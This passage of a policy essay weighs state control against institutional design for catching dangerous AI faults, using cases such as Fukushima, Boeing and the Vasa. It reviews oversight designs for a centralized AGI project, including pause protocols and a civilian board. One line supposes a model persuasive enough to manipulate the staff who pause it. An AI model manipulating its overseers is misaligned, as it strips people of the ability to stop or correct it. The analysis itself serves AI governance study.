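Thierer's R Street Institute essay of June 8, 2026, adds the problem of regulatory capture. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to see the public interest as the interest of the existing companies. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that the government should abolish it, which it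 did. The example is useful on price regulation, but a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, handled airline safety, and the government kept it. The board also regulated private airlines, which shows that capture doesn't require public ownership. And abolishing the regulator is a poor remedy when an industry endangers people who aren't its customers.

Like Thierer, Crews trusts markets as a way to discover what works. He says they are also essential for discovering and containing risks, and he would rely on insurance, contracts and competition to do this. But insurers charge only for harm that a court might make their client pay for, which leaves out the largest catastrophes. Crews also believes that federal agencies lack expertise and that government programs rarely end once they begin. The point about expertise is awkward for him because he also objects to a global network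 of AI institutes that might supply it.

Crews's and Thierer's institutes would probably oppose state direction of AI even if it were perfectly safe. Crews, who writes an annual survey of federal regulation called *Ten Thousand Commandments*, wants to bar Washington from subsidizing favored technologies at all. Thierer is less absolute, since he accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation as better answers to AI's problems. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, and NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, take the same side. Because these four organizations share a starting point, their agreement doesn't amount to four independent findings. Most of their evidence concerns favoritism and free speech. Thierer reports, for instance, that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licenses over their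 news coverage. Such an official might well pressure an AI company, but Thierer doesn't connect that pressure to dangerous faults.

### Projects too prominent to cancel

In 1628 King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden was impatient to have his new warship, the *Vasa*. Before it sailed, thirty men ran back and forth across the deck to test its stability, and the ship rolled so badly that an admiral stopped the test. The *Vasa* sailed anyway and capsized within minutes of leaving harbor. It has become a case study in the management of ambitious new products, and Psych Safety's *Safety & Learning from Disasters* lists that study first in its guide to research on catastrophes.

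Political economy offers one explanation for why such projects continue. A leader who cancels a prestige project takes the blame at once, but by continuing it may leave that blame to a successor. Each taxpayer bears little of the cost, while contractors and workers know they would lose from cancellation. Investors eventually stop funding a failing private project, but the managers of a state project may expect the treasury to cover its losses, which economists call a soft budget constraint.

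Leaders may also find it harder to abandon a failing project that they chose themselves. Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* describes an experiment in which business students played executives dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it was doing badly gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice. A president who has announced a national AI project on television has far more to defend than a student in a classroom exercise.

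National rivalry makes this worse. Drexel notes that the prestige of nuclear weapons helped drive their spread, and thinks either superpower might launch an Apollo-scale effort if an AI milestone promised enough prestige. If that effort employed all the country's leading researchers, no domestic competitor could show that a safer design was possible, and officials would have to take the word of the people running it that its risks were unavoidable.

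But governments do sometimes cancel projects. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, before one had flown. The project was easier to cancel because Congress hadn't promised the plane to anyone. Britain, by contrast, had signed a treaty with France in 1962 to build the Concorde supersonic airliner, with no clause for backing out. A new British government wanted to leave two years later and found that it couldn't do so cheaply. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. A government can also create a rival where none exists. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos.

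The prestige argument is strongest against a single national project, particularly one whose sponsor also controls its budget. It is weak against research grants or subsidies spread over many companies. It also doesn't fit China's AI industry very well, since Chinese firms and cities compete with one another, although they might all share a national target that nobody dares to question.

### Private firms also hide faults

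Supporters of state direction can reply that companies do all of this too. Employees of General Motors knew for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags. The company began its recall only in 2014, even though the government had not ordered anyone to keep quiet. Its compensation fund eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths.

Research on accidents supports the reply. In *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, Taylor, Carhart and colleagues examined twelve disasters in very different industries and found similar organizational and cultural causes. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) lists amnesia among the general obstacles to learning, along with ignored whistleblowers and unwelcome bad news. The Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 killed 72 people in London, in a democracy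 with a famously aggressive press. Psych Safety's *Catastrophe and Systemic Change* recounts the argument of a survivor, also a safety consultant, that officials there mistake identifying a lesson for learning it. Disaster amnesia is therefore common, though Chinese censorship probably makes it worse.

Companies also promote the race that supposedly forces them to hurry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War." Khlaaf and Myers West write that AI companies have largely been deciding for themselves how much risk the public should bear. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, that experts in a democracy should measure a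 risk and let society decide whether to accept it.

This reply shows that private firms aren't naturally candid, but it doesn't show that they are as hard to expose as a government. The General Motors case came to light because the family of a dead driver sued, and their engineer discovered that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. A government that owned the carmaker could have claimed secrecy or immunity from suit, and it would also have had influence over the safety regulator. Schneier and Sanders answer that Congress could oversee public AI laboratories more rigorously than venture capitalists have overseen private ones. That is possible, but members of Congress with a laboratory in their district would have some reason to be lenient.

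## The case that institutional design matters more than state control

If companies and governments both hide faults, who owns an AI program may matter less than how it is organized. On this view, state direction can make a country better or worse at catching dangerous faults, depending on details such as who appoints the inspectors and whether anyone can overrule them.

The idea comes from research on economic growth. In *Embedded Autonomy*, the sociologist Peter Evans (1995) compared how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. He considered it sterile to argue about how much states intervene, since they all do, and thought scholars should ask what kind of intervention they choose. For example, South Korea's government founded the steelmaker POSCO, put billions of dollars into it and kept control for decades, and the company succeeded. The Delhi administration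 intervened far more modestly when it refused to let a company close a textile mill that was losing money and discharging toxic waste in a crowded district. Officials wanted to protect the jobs, but four years after the company applied, they were still refusing, even though the workers now wanted the mill to close so they could collect their severance pay.

### Close enough to know, independent enough to refuse

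Evans attributes South Korea's success to "embedded autonomy". A bureaucracy is autonomous if it recruits on merit and offers long careers, so that officials pursue its goals instead of their own or a favored firm's. It is embedded if those officials are in constant contact with industry. Evans argues that neither quality works alone, because isolated officials don't know enough to make good decisions, and well-connected officials in a weak organization end up doing favors for firms.

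Japan's MITI had both selective recruitment and close ties to industry. In some years only 2 or 3 percent of applicants passed the higher civil service exam, and by one estimate the deputy directors of MITI's industry bureaus may have spent most of their time with company executives. Officials did take jobs in business when they retired, but a committee in their ministry assigned those jobs, so they had less opportunity to earn one by helping a particular firm.

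South Korea offers a comparison within one country. Under President Syngman Rhee, only about 4 percent of higher civil service entrants came through the exam. Rhee relied on donations from businessmen, and favors were rampant. Park Chung Hee, who took power in a coup in 1961, raised the share about fivefold. His government was also very close to big business, but it got industrial growth in return. This is good evidence that the quality of the bureaucracy matters, though the coup also changed much else.

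Evans was writing about growth, so applying his idea to safety is an analogy. An embedded AI safety agency would have engineers who worked inside the labs, tested models before release and knew the staff well enough to hear about problems that official forms don't cover. To be autonomous, it would need its own budget, legal powers and careers that didn't depend on the labs' goodwill. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the difficulty of being both embedded and autonomous. Leaving regulation to other agencies makes it easier for an institute to work with companies, but it separates the people who understand the models from the people who can issue orders.

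Hiring may be the hardest part, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for, and own shares in, the companies that build them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests three remedies for private oversight bodies, which a public agency could copy: make staff sell their shares, keep recent industry employees off the board, and cap the proportion of staff from industry. None of these solves the problem of pay. By 1986, South Korea's top civil servants earned less than half as much as senior managers at big companies, and Evans feared that the best graduates would stop applying.

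The main objection to embedded autonomy is that it can be hard to tell from regulatory capture. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) lists shared professional networks and reliance on industry's information among the ways companies capture regulators, and these are much the same ties that Evans admires. To tell the two apart, it is fairer to ask whether the agency has ever refused a powerful company something it badly wanted, and whether the officials who refused kept their jobs, than to judge the ties by how things turned out.

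The analogy is also imperfect because the successful officials Evans studied mostly helped firms, and he thought policing them was a poor way to build an industry. A company has less reason to confide in an official who can stop its product than in one who can offer it cheap credit.

An agency could also have close ties to the people who would be harmed. Evans found something like this in Kerala, a poor Indian state with strong organizations of peasants and workers. If a rural health center went unstaffed for a few days, residents would demonstrate at the regional government office. Kerala's infant mortality was less than half of Brazil's, although its income per person was about a third below India's average. For AI, the equivalent might be regular contact with hospitals, banks and unions. These groups would notice everyday failures quickly, but they would be unlikely to press the agency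 about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

### Seven safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers the most extreme form of state direction, in which the US government puts AGI development into a single project under its direct control. She asks how to make that project less dangerous, and takes no position on whether it should happen or how likely it is.

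The paper announces four priorities but sets out only three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay able to abandon rapid development if it looks unsafe, and plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists. Hastings-Woodhouse then proposes seven features:

1. Information escalation. Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a danger list. Staff can also demand a formal review of a safety dispute and stay anonymous by having someone else represent them.
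2. Pause protocols. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people.
3. Board oversight. Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the power to forbid the training of a larger model or its use inside the project.
4. Audit and risk monitoring. One team checks whether the project follows its safety rules. Another estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage and has no part in managing the risk.
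5. A geopolitics division. It tracks rival countries and plans for crises, such as the theft of a model or an attempted coup by insiders. It is separate from the builders, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
6. A verification project. A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a future treaty on AI.
7. A plan for automated research. The project limits how far AI systems may speed up its own work, because a 30-fold speedup could require 30 times as many hours of human review.

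Several of these ideas come from other fields. Any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cable. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt an American intelligence system called CRITIC. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Some details are specific to AI. The person who carries out a pause should have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it is persuasive enough to manipulate them.

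The most demanding rule reverses the burden of proof. Before the project trains a model, uses it internally or gives it new permissions, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the step is safe. A supermajority of the board must then approve. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Following her rules would therefore delay AGI, and she thinks the project should accept the delay.

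A government that had started the project to beat China might not accept it. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and a new president revoked it in January 2025. An act of Congress is harder to undo, but a president could still nominate compliant board members or leave seats empty. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that agencies have sometimes retaliated against dissenters despite formal bans, and that fear of a rival could affect the board's judgment. She leaves aside the danger of concentrating so much power in one project.

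*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest independence rating to oversight bodies with guaranteed independence, broad investigative powers and direct means of enforcement. Her board might score well on the day Congress created it, but the rating would be little help in predicting how the board would act when a president wanted a model released.

### Private companies under public rules

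In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a rival design in which one or more private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would set the safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. The companies would strengthen their internal governance, and countries would add whatever international agreements they could reach. In a revised version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", though today's arrangements only partly match it.

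The government could still block a product or halt work on more advanced models. Bostrom thinks wide ownership would also reduce the danger from rivalry, because a country that owned perhaps 20 percent of the leading American company would have less reason to race against or sabotage it. He expects this effect to be small at present. He also values having both a company and a government with real power, under ordinary law and some public scrutiny. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was so secret that Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn of it until President Roosevelt died.

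Bostrom is neutral on whether there should be one company or several. Several would be closer to the present situation, while a single company could slow down at a dangerous moment without losing to a competitor. He also recognizes that ordinary regulation may be too slow, and suggests placing government representatives inside the company or creating a board to monitor it continuously. This is close to embedded autonomy, and might resemble Hastings-Woodhouse's project in practice. Both designs need well-informed people who don't work for the builders and have the power to stop them.

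But Bostrom leaves the details of the safety rules out of his paper, so he explains who would own the companies much better than who would find their faults. Critics cited in *open global investment comparisons and critique* complain that his model doesn't deal with rogue AI or misuse and doesn't build toward a pause. Bostrom replies that the model can be extended to cover most of these problems, but that a pause would fit better in a different proposal. Another critic, Wei Dai, objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom is reluctant to punish people for following existing incentives, though he would accept higher taxes that stopped well short of confiscation.

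The protections against seizure could also hinder safety. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will defend the company's independence. But those shareholders would lose money in a long safety halt, so they would probably resist that too. He also suggests putting some data centers abroad to make seizure harder, but this would make it harder for an American regulator to shut them down.

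Washington might also break its promise. During the Second World War, the United States agreed to continue full cooperation with Britain on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation with the McMahon Act of 1946. Bostrom discusses this case and puts more trust in the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Senator Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies less than a year after the first version of Bostrom's paper appeared.

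### Five questions that divide the three positions

Supporters of state direction, its critics and people who emphasize design disagree about five questions that history can help to answer:

1. The dual mandate. Can one body promote a technology and also police it? Critics of state direction expect promotion to win. People who emphasize design think that separating the two jobs may solve the problem, provided that the safety body has real power.
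2. Targets. A deadline can push people to skip tests, but a government can also set targets for safety. The disagreement is over which target officials will sacrifice when they can't meet both.
3. The flow of bad news. Supporters point out that a state can compel disclosure. Critics reply that officials may punish whoever brings the news, or keep it secret.
4. The state's power over supported firms. A government that pays a company can demand quality in return, unless the company has become too important to punish. Evans found that this power can fade with success. Once computer firms in Brazil, India and South Korea were strong enough to attract foreign partners such as IBM, they needed their governments less.
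5. The race. A single national program would end competition at home but might alarm rivals abroad. The research group Forethought has compared one project with several.

### How to read the historical record

Disasters leave more evidence than quiet successes. The Challenger accident led to a public inquiry, but a sensible decision by engineers to postpone a launch would not have. A country that investigates its accidents can also look more dangerous than one that hides them. Studies of industrial policy can have the opposite bias, because scholars are more likely to study a steelmaker that succeeds in world markets than one that loses money. Evans himself warns against generalizing from POSCO.

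Counts also need denominators. A fall in coal mine deaths could mean that mines have become safer or that fewer people work in them, so deaths per miner or per ton of coal are more useful. For frontier AI, the denominator is very small. Suppose developers release 30 models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one in all 30 would have been about 4 percent. With a risk of 1 in 100, it would have been about 74 percent. Thirty safe releases are therefore only weak evidence against a risk of 1 percent per release, which would be alarmingly high for a catastrophe.

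Finally, each state case should be compared with a private one from the same industry and period. Evans compared countries within one industry because differences between Korean steel and Indian textiles may reflect the industries more than the governments. For the same reason, a state nuclear reactor should be compared with a private reactor, not a private software company. Even then, the state's projects may have been harder from the start. South Korea's government built POSCO when private companies were unlikely to do so, and governments often take over firms that are already failing. A private company's good safety record may also be partly due to public inspectors.

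## Can the body that promotes a technology also police it?

Japan's economy ministry was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power before the Fukushima accident, one of the two worst nuclear accidents in history. Japan's inquiries documented this dual mandate in unusual detail. China's Ministry of Railways had the same two roles for rail when two trains collided near Wenzhou.

A regulator with a dual mandate has a legal duty to both promote and police an industry, but it may still refuse a license. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without such a mandate. Japan had both problems at once, so telling how much harm each did takes some care and some comparison with other countries.

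### A safety agency inside the energy ministry

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Japan's government sped up the development of nuclear power to make the country's energy supply more secure. By 2011 Japan had 54 reactors, which provided around 30 percent of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Private utilities owned and ran most of them in pursuit of a national goal.

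The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* traces how Japan's rules developed in steps. In 1978, after a radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* alarmed the public, parliament created an advisory Nuclear Safety Commission. The same reform put MITI, the ministry responsible for developing nuclear power, in charge of licensing commercial reactors. In 1999 an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers, and the government raised the commission's staff from 20 to 92. In January 2001, MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and a new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) opened inside METI's energy agency, which planned the national energy supply.

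The government created NISA, with a staff of about 260, in a reorganization partly intended to strengthen nuclear safety. In 2007 a visiting IAEA team commended Japan for updating its legal framework. So neither Japanese reformers nor foreign experts treated NISA's position inside METI as an urgent danger, though it looks like an obvious mistake now.

### A letter about cracked reactors

On July 3, 2000, an inspector who had worked for a subsidiary of General Electric wrote to the Japanese authorities, giving his name and address. He reported that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's largest utility, had falsified reports about cracks at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Officials asked TEPCO about it the next day, and TEPCO replied within hours that it couldn't confirm the problem. An inspection that September found nothing. Officials also gave TEPCO the man's name, against government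 policy, according to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002).

NISA inherited the case six months later and did little better. TEPCO's timeline shows that the company was asked to investigate the No. 1 reactor over something that had happened at No. 3, and that NISA suggested TEPCO itself ask GE about another allegation. *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that by some accounts NISA couldn't confirm the tip because TEPCO had destroyed inspection records and quietly repaired the equipment.

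The public learned of all this in 2002. TEPCO's list of the hidden faults shows that in 1994, for example, its staff found cracks in one reactor's core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel, and told the ministry only about those that ran almost all the way around. TEPCO later admitted to nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N plants*. *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis* relays a newspaper report that MITI had conspired with the company to suppress the tip. The evidence for that charge is thin, but even if it is false, the regulator had investigated the suspected fraud mainly by asking TEPCO about it.

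Parliament responded with tougher rules on quality assurance and a new technical body to help with inspections. It left NISA inside METI.

### Warnings about the sea

In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guidelines, and NISA asked utilities to check their old reactors against them. The request had little legal force. TEPCO's final reports were due in June 2009, but the company privately moved its deadline to January 2016. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had added none of the required reinforcements to Fukushima Daiichi's first three reactors.

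NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, which the plant needed to cool its reactors. NISA gave TEPCO no specific orders, told the public nothing and kept no records of its instructions. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) recounts that TEPCO engineers presented a simulation of a larger tsunami than the company had planned for, and that senior managers dismissed it as "academic".

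In the most revealing episode, NISA told the utilities that they didn't need to consider a complete loss of power, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write the justification for that decision. A regulator that does this has stopped checking the companies, whichever ministry it belongs to.

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site to a depth of 4 meters around the reactors that were later damaged, and knocked out most of the emergency generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Radiation killed nobody directly, but 60 patients died that month from complications of the evacuation.

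### What the inquiries blamed

Four inquiries followed. Opposition parties doubted that the cabinet would investigate itself fairly, so parliament set up its own commission, the first in Japan's constitutional history. Its ten members included two doctors, two scientists, two lawyers, a diplomat and a resident of the affected area, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In six months they held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people and visited nuclear plants nine times. They also mailed a survey to 21,000 evacuated households, and about half replied. They opened almost all of their meetings to the public. They also had parliament's power to demand documents, which they needed because NISA ignored several requests for the evidence about the power-loss rule.

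The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade" and described a typical case of regulatory capture. It attributed the capture to the fact that NISA, the nuclear regulator, belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, its staff knew less than the companies did, and the utilities' lobbying association worked hard to weaken or delay new rules.

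The commission also noted that regulators had assured the public for years that the plants were safe. A strict new rule would have implied that those assurances were wrong and might have helped opponents of nuclear power win lawsuits over existing reactors, so both regulators and companies had a reason to leave the rules alone. Separating NISA from the ministry that promoted nuclear power would not have removed this reason, because any regulator is embarrassed to find that something it approved is dangerous.

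In his foreword, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority and other habits of Japanese culture. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. In the main text, the commission instead said the root causes lay in organizational and regulatory systems.

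Culture may have made dissent harder, but it does not adequately explain the Fukushima Daiichi disaster. The Onagawa plant, run by another Japanese utility, was closer to the epicenter and survived, largely because its builders had put it almost 15 meters above the sea. The commission considered this lucky, since the margin was small. Still, Onagawa shows that people with the same culture could make a safer choice. A purely institutional explanation is also inadequate, because NISA supervised both plants. A company's own engineering decisions can matter more than culture or regulatory institutions.

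The government's own inquiry, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, interviewed almost 800 people, mostly in private, hoping they would speak freely. It had no legal power to compel them. *Lessons From Fukushima*, which compares all four inquiries, found that Hatamura's committee criticized TEPCO plainly but was vague about the regulators. The committee called the government's emergency preparation reasonable "to a certain extent" and didn't discuss collusion. Where it explained the regulators' failures, it pointed to a lack of staff, technical knowledge and authority over the utilities. It nevertheless recommended separating safety regulation from promotion.

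A separate agency would help if NISA's officials understood the danger and kept quiet to please METI, but it would help much less if they didn't know enough to argue with TEPCO's engineers. The evidence suggests both were true. A third inquiry, organized by a private foundation, complained that Japanese officials change jobs every two or three years, too often to become experts.

### The new regulator and its homework

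Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The cabinet had proposed an agency under the environment minister, but the opposition insisted on a commission that no minister could command. Its chair serves a fixed five-year term, and staff who join from other ministries are not supposed to go back. The authority can force old reactors to meet new standards, which NISA could only request.

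The authority has ruled against powerful companies. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running the huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after security failures, and it kept the ban in place for more than two years. By then the state owned most of TEPCO's voting shares, so the authority was blocking a company that the government controlled and wanted to see profitable. In 2024 it formally refused to let a reactor restart for the first time, because there might be an active fault under the reactor, at Tsuruga.

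Ten years after the accident, Asia Pacific Initiative, the foundation that had organized the private inquiry, examined what had changed. Its *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* praises the new laws but concludes that checking compliance had crowded out thinking about safety. For example, inspectors wanted utilities to chain down emergency power trucks and fire engines so that an earthquake wouldn't tip them over, but workers would then lose time removing the chains in an emergency. Utilities also avoided making optional safety improvements, because any change would bring another round of reviews.

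In *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the review's conclusion, Suzuki calls this "homework" regulation. The regulator sets the assignment, the company completes it, and everyone treats a passing grade as proof of safety. Suzuki fears this has created a new myth of safety, in which people assume the regulator has thought of everything. He also believes the authority's independence has turned into isolation, because it will rarely talk to companies in private. He would prefer regulators to set goals, let companies choose how to meet them, and discuss problems with the companies more freely.

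Suzuki is right that no checklist can cover every danger. But some of the complaints came from a TEPCO executive, who stood to gain from lighter regulation. A former NISA official told the same review that utilities still seemed to expect regulators to give in after enough lobbying.

More recent events also make a friendlier relationship look risky. Chubu Electric, another private utility, wanted to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, on a coast where scientists expect a huge earthquake. It had to show the authority how strongly the ground might shake. It said it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and chosen the one closest to the average. In fact, its employees had picked the set they wanted and then chosen 19 others that made it look average. A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, as Xinhua's *Investigation confirms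 data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports.

Chubu Electric began falsifying earthquake safety data by about 2012, and senior managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News. A regulator with full legal independence therefore reviewed false data for more than a decade and caught the fraud only after a whistleblower contacted it. The regulator then investigated for months and suspended its review in December 2025, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The company's president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its applications. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that, as of November 26, 2026, the company's penalties included asking a retired president to voluntarily return half of six months' pay.

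Like the case of the 2000 letter, this one involved a private utility, false data and an informant. In the earlier case, officials passed the informant's name to the company and took two years to establish what had happened. In the later one, the regulator investigated and stopped the process, and the two reactors stayed shut throughout. Separation seems to have improved the response to bad news without making the regulator much better at finding it. Some of the improvement may be due to Fukushima, since a disaster of that size would make almost any regulator more careful for a while.

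### The American split of 1974

The United States had separated promotion from regulation much earlier. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to keep it safe. By the early 1970s, scientists at the commission's own laboratories were questioning whether emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused the commission of trying to silence those scientists. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work between an agency that developed energy technology and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed and inspected reactors.

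Just over four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that the regulator was preoccupied with licensing plants and that some of the old promotional attitude had survived the legal split. This isn't surprising, since many of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission.

The regulator became tougher after Three Mile Island, and no American power reactor has had a comparable accident since. But it could still be lenient. In late 2001 its staff suspected dangerous cracking at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year, but managers let the owner run it until mid-February. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.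 The regulator's own inspector general concluded that the delay had been allowed largely to save the company money. In this case a private company influenced a regulator that was separate and had no duty to promote the industry.

Separating a regulator from the ministry that promotes a technology keeps the ministry from giving it orders, but protects it less against a president who supervises both. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up its licensing. The next month he fired one of its members, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no reason.

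### Forged certificates in South Korea

South Korea separated its nuclear regulator from the science ministry in October 2011, partly in response to Fukushima. A year later, the government announced that eight suppliers had forged quality certificates for more than 7,000 reactor parts. In May 2013, after an anonymous tip, the new regulator found that a testing company had faked results for safety cables, which carry signals operators would need in an accident. By October, prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former head of the state-owned company that runs the country's reactors.

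The forgeries show a problem that independence doesn't fix. The regulator relied on certificates from companies that had a reason to lie. A supplier wanted its cable to pass, and the testing company wanted the supplier's business. The state-owned buyer was supposed to check both, but some of its managers were taking bribes. Many of the forgeries dated from before the reform, so they don't show that independence caused the problem or failed to prevent it from starting.

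Once the regulator knew, it shut down two reactors and kept a third offline just before a summer of electricity shortages. This was expensive for the state-owned operator and unpopular with the government, which had to ask people to turn down their air conditioning. A regulator inside the energy ministry would probably have found the decision harder to make.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

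Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing is a private company, and no ministry had planned the aircraft. Its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), once had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate its safety. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation in 1996, after an airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people.

The conflict of interest reappeared inside the company. Under a program that Congress had encouraged, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of its work certifying the plane. These employees were supposed to represent the public, but Boeing paid their salaries and was in a hurry to compete with Airbus. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they saw potential undue pressure. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made this software much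 more powerful late in the design, and some of the FAA's experts were still working from a description of the weaker version.

The FAA had no simple alternative to delegation. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the delegated work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. But a lack of staff doesn't explain the agency's response to the first crash. It sent pilots new instructions and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, even though its own analysts estimated that without a fix, the aircraft might have 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

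This case is awkward for critics of state direction, because a private firm produced much the same conflict without any industrial policy. It is also awkward for supporters, because a government that wants to take over certification from companies must first find the people to do it.

### Model testers in an AI ministry

Some governments now house their AI model testers in the ministry that promotes AI, which repeats much of METI's arrangement with NISA. Suppose the minister has promised a national model by December, and in November the testers find that it helps users make a biological weapon. The testers can write a report, but the minister decides whether anyone else reads it and whether the launch goes ahead. Even an honest minister would be tempted to ask for another test, hoping for a better result.

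Separating promotion from regulation would remove that temptation from the person who decides. The Japanese and Korean regulators both stopped reactors at great cost to companies their governments owned or depended on. So the power to delay or withdraw a model should be the first to move from the ministry to an independent body whose leaders serve fixed terms. The testers should also report directly to that body and to the legislature, because when NISA kept silent about the tsunami risk, nobody outside was in a position to object.

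None of this would stop a developer from submitting misleading results, and the Hamaoka trick would be easy to copy in AI. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10 percent of test runs. A batch of 20 runs has about a 12 percent chance of showing no problem. If the developer runs ten batches and submits only the cleanest, that chance rises to about 73 percent. The testers therefore need to run the tests themselves, or at least see every run. They also need a way to receive tips without asking the developer first.

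Moving the testers out of the ministry has drawbacks, because a ministry can often give them computing power and a working relationship with the labs. An independent body that can't do its own tests may rely on company employees, as the FAA did, or on a checklist, as Japan's authority did. A slow or timid one would also delay useful products, as idle reactors left Japan burning more coal and gas.

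For a country with few experts, a reasonable compromise would be to give another body the power to stop a model immediately, but leave the testing laboratory where it is for a few years. The danger is that the government never moves the laboratory. Japan kept NISA inside METI after the scandal of 2002, and moved nuclear regulation out of the ministry only after the Fukushima meltdown.

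## Do targets and deadlines push safety aside?

Moving safety regulators out of a ministry changes who gives them orders, but officials also respond to what their superiors count. A railway minister can easily see how many kilometers of track opened this year, but nobody can count the crashes that inspectors prevented.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed what happens when a person has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. Their example is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests don't measure.

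In the model, a worker divides attention freely between two tasks, only one of which is measured. The worker receives αx + β, where x is measured output, α is the bonus per unit and β is a fixed salary. Any bonus above zero makes an hour on the measured task worth more to the worker than an hour on the other, so the other task gets no attention. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind taking financial risks. This result depends on the assumption that people will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as they are asked.

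A less extreme version of the model is more realistic. Suppose an official has 40 hours a week to divide between speeding up a new railway and checking its safety equipment, and she cares about both. Her first hour on either task gives her satisfaction worth $39, her second $38, and so on. With no bonus, she splits her time evenly. Then the ministry pays her for every hour's worth of construction progress. The last column calculates the railway's value by multiplying the hours spent on each task, so a railway nobody has checked is worth nothing.

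| Bonus per hour of progress | Hours on construction | Hours on safety checks | Value of the railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $10 | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| $20 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
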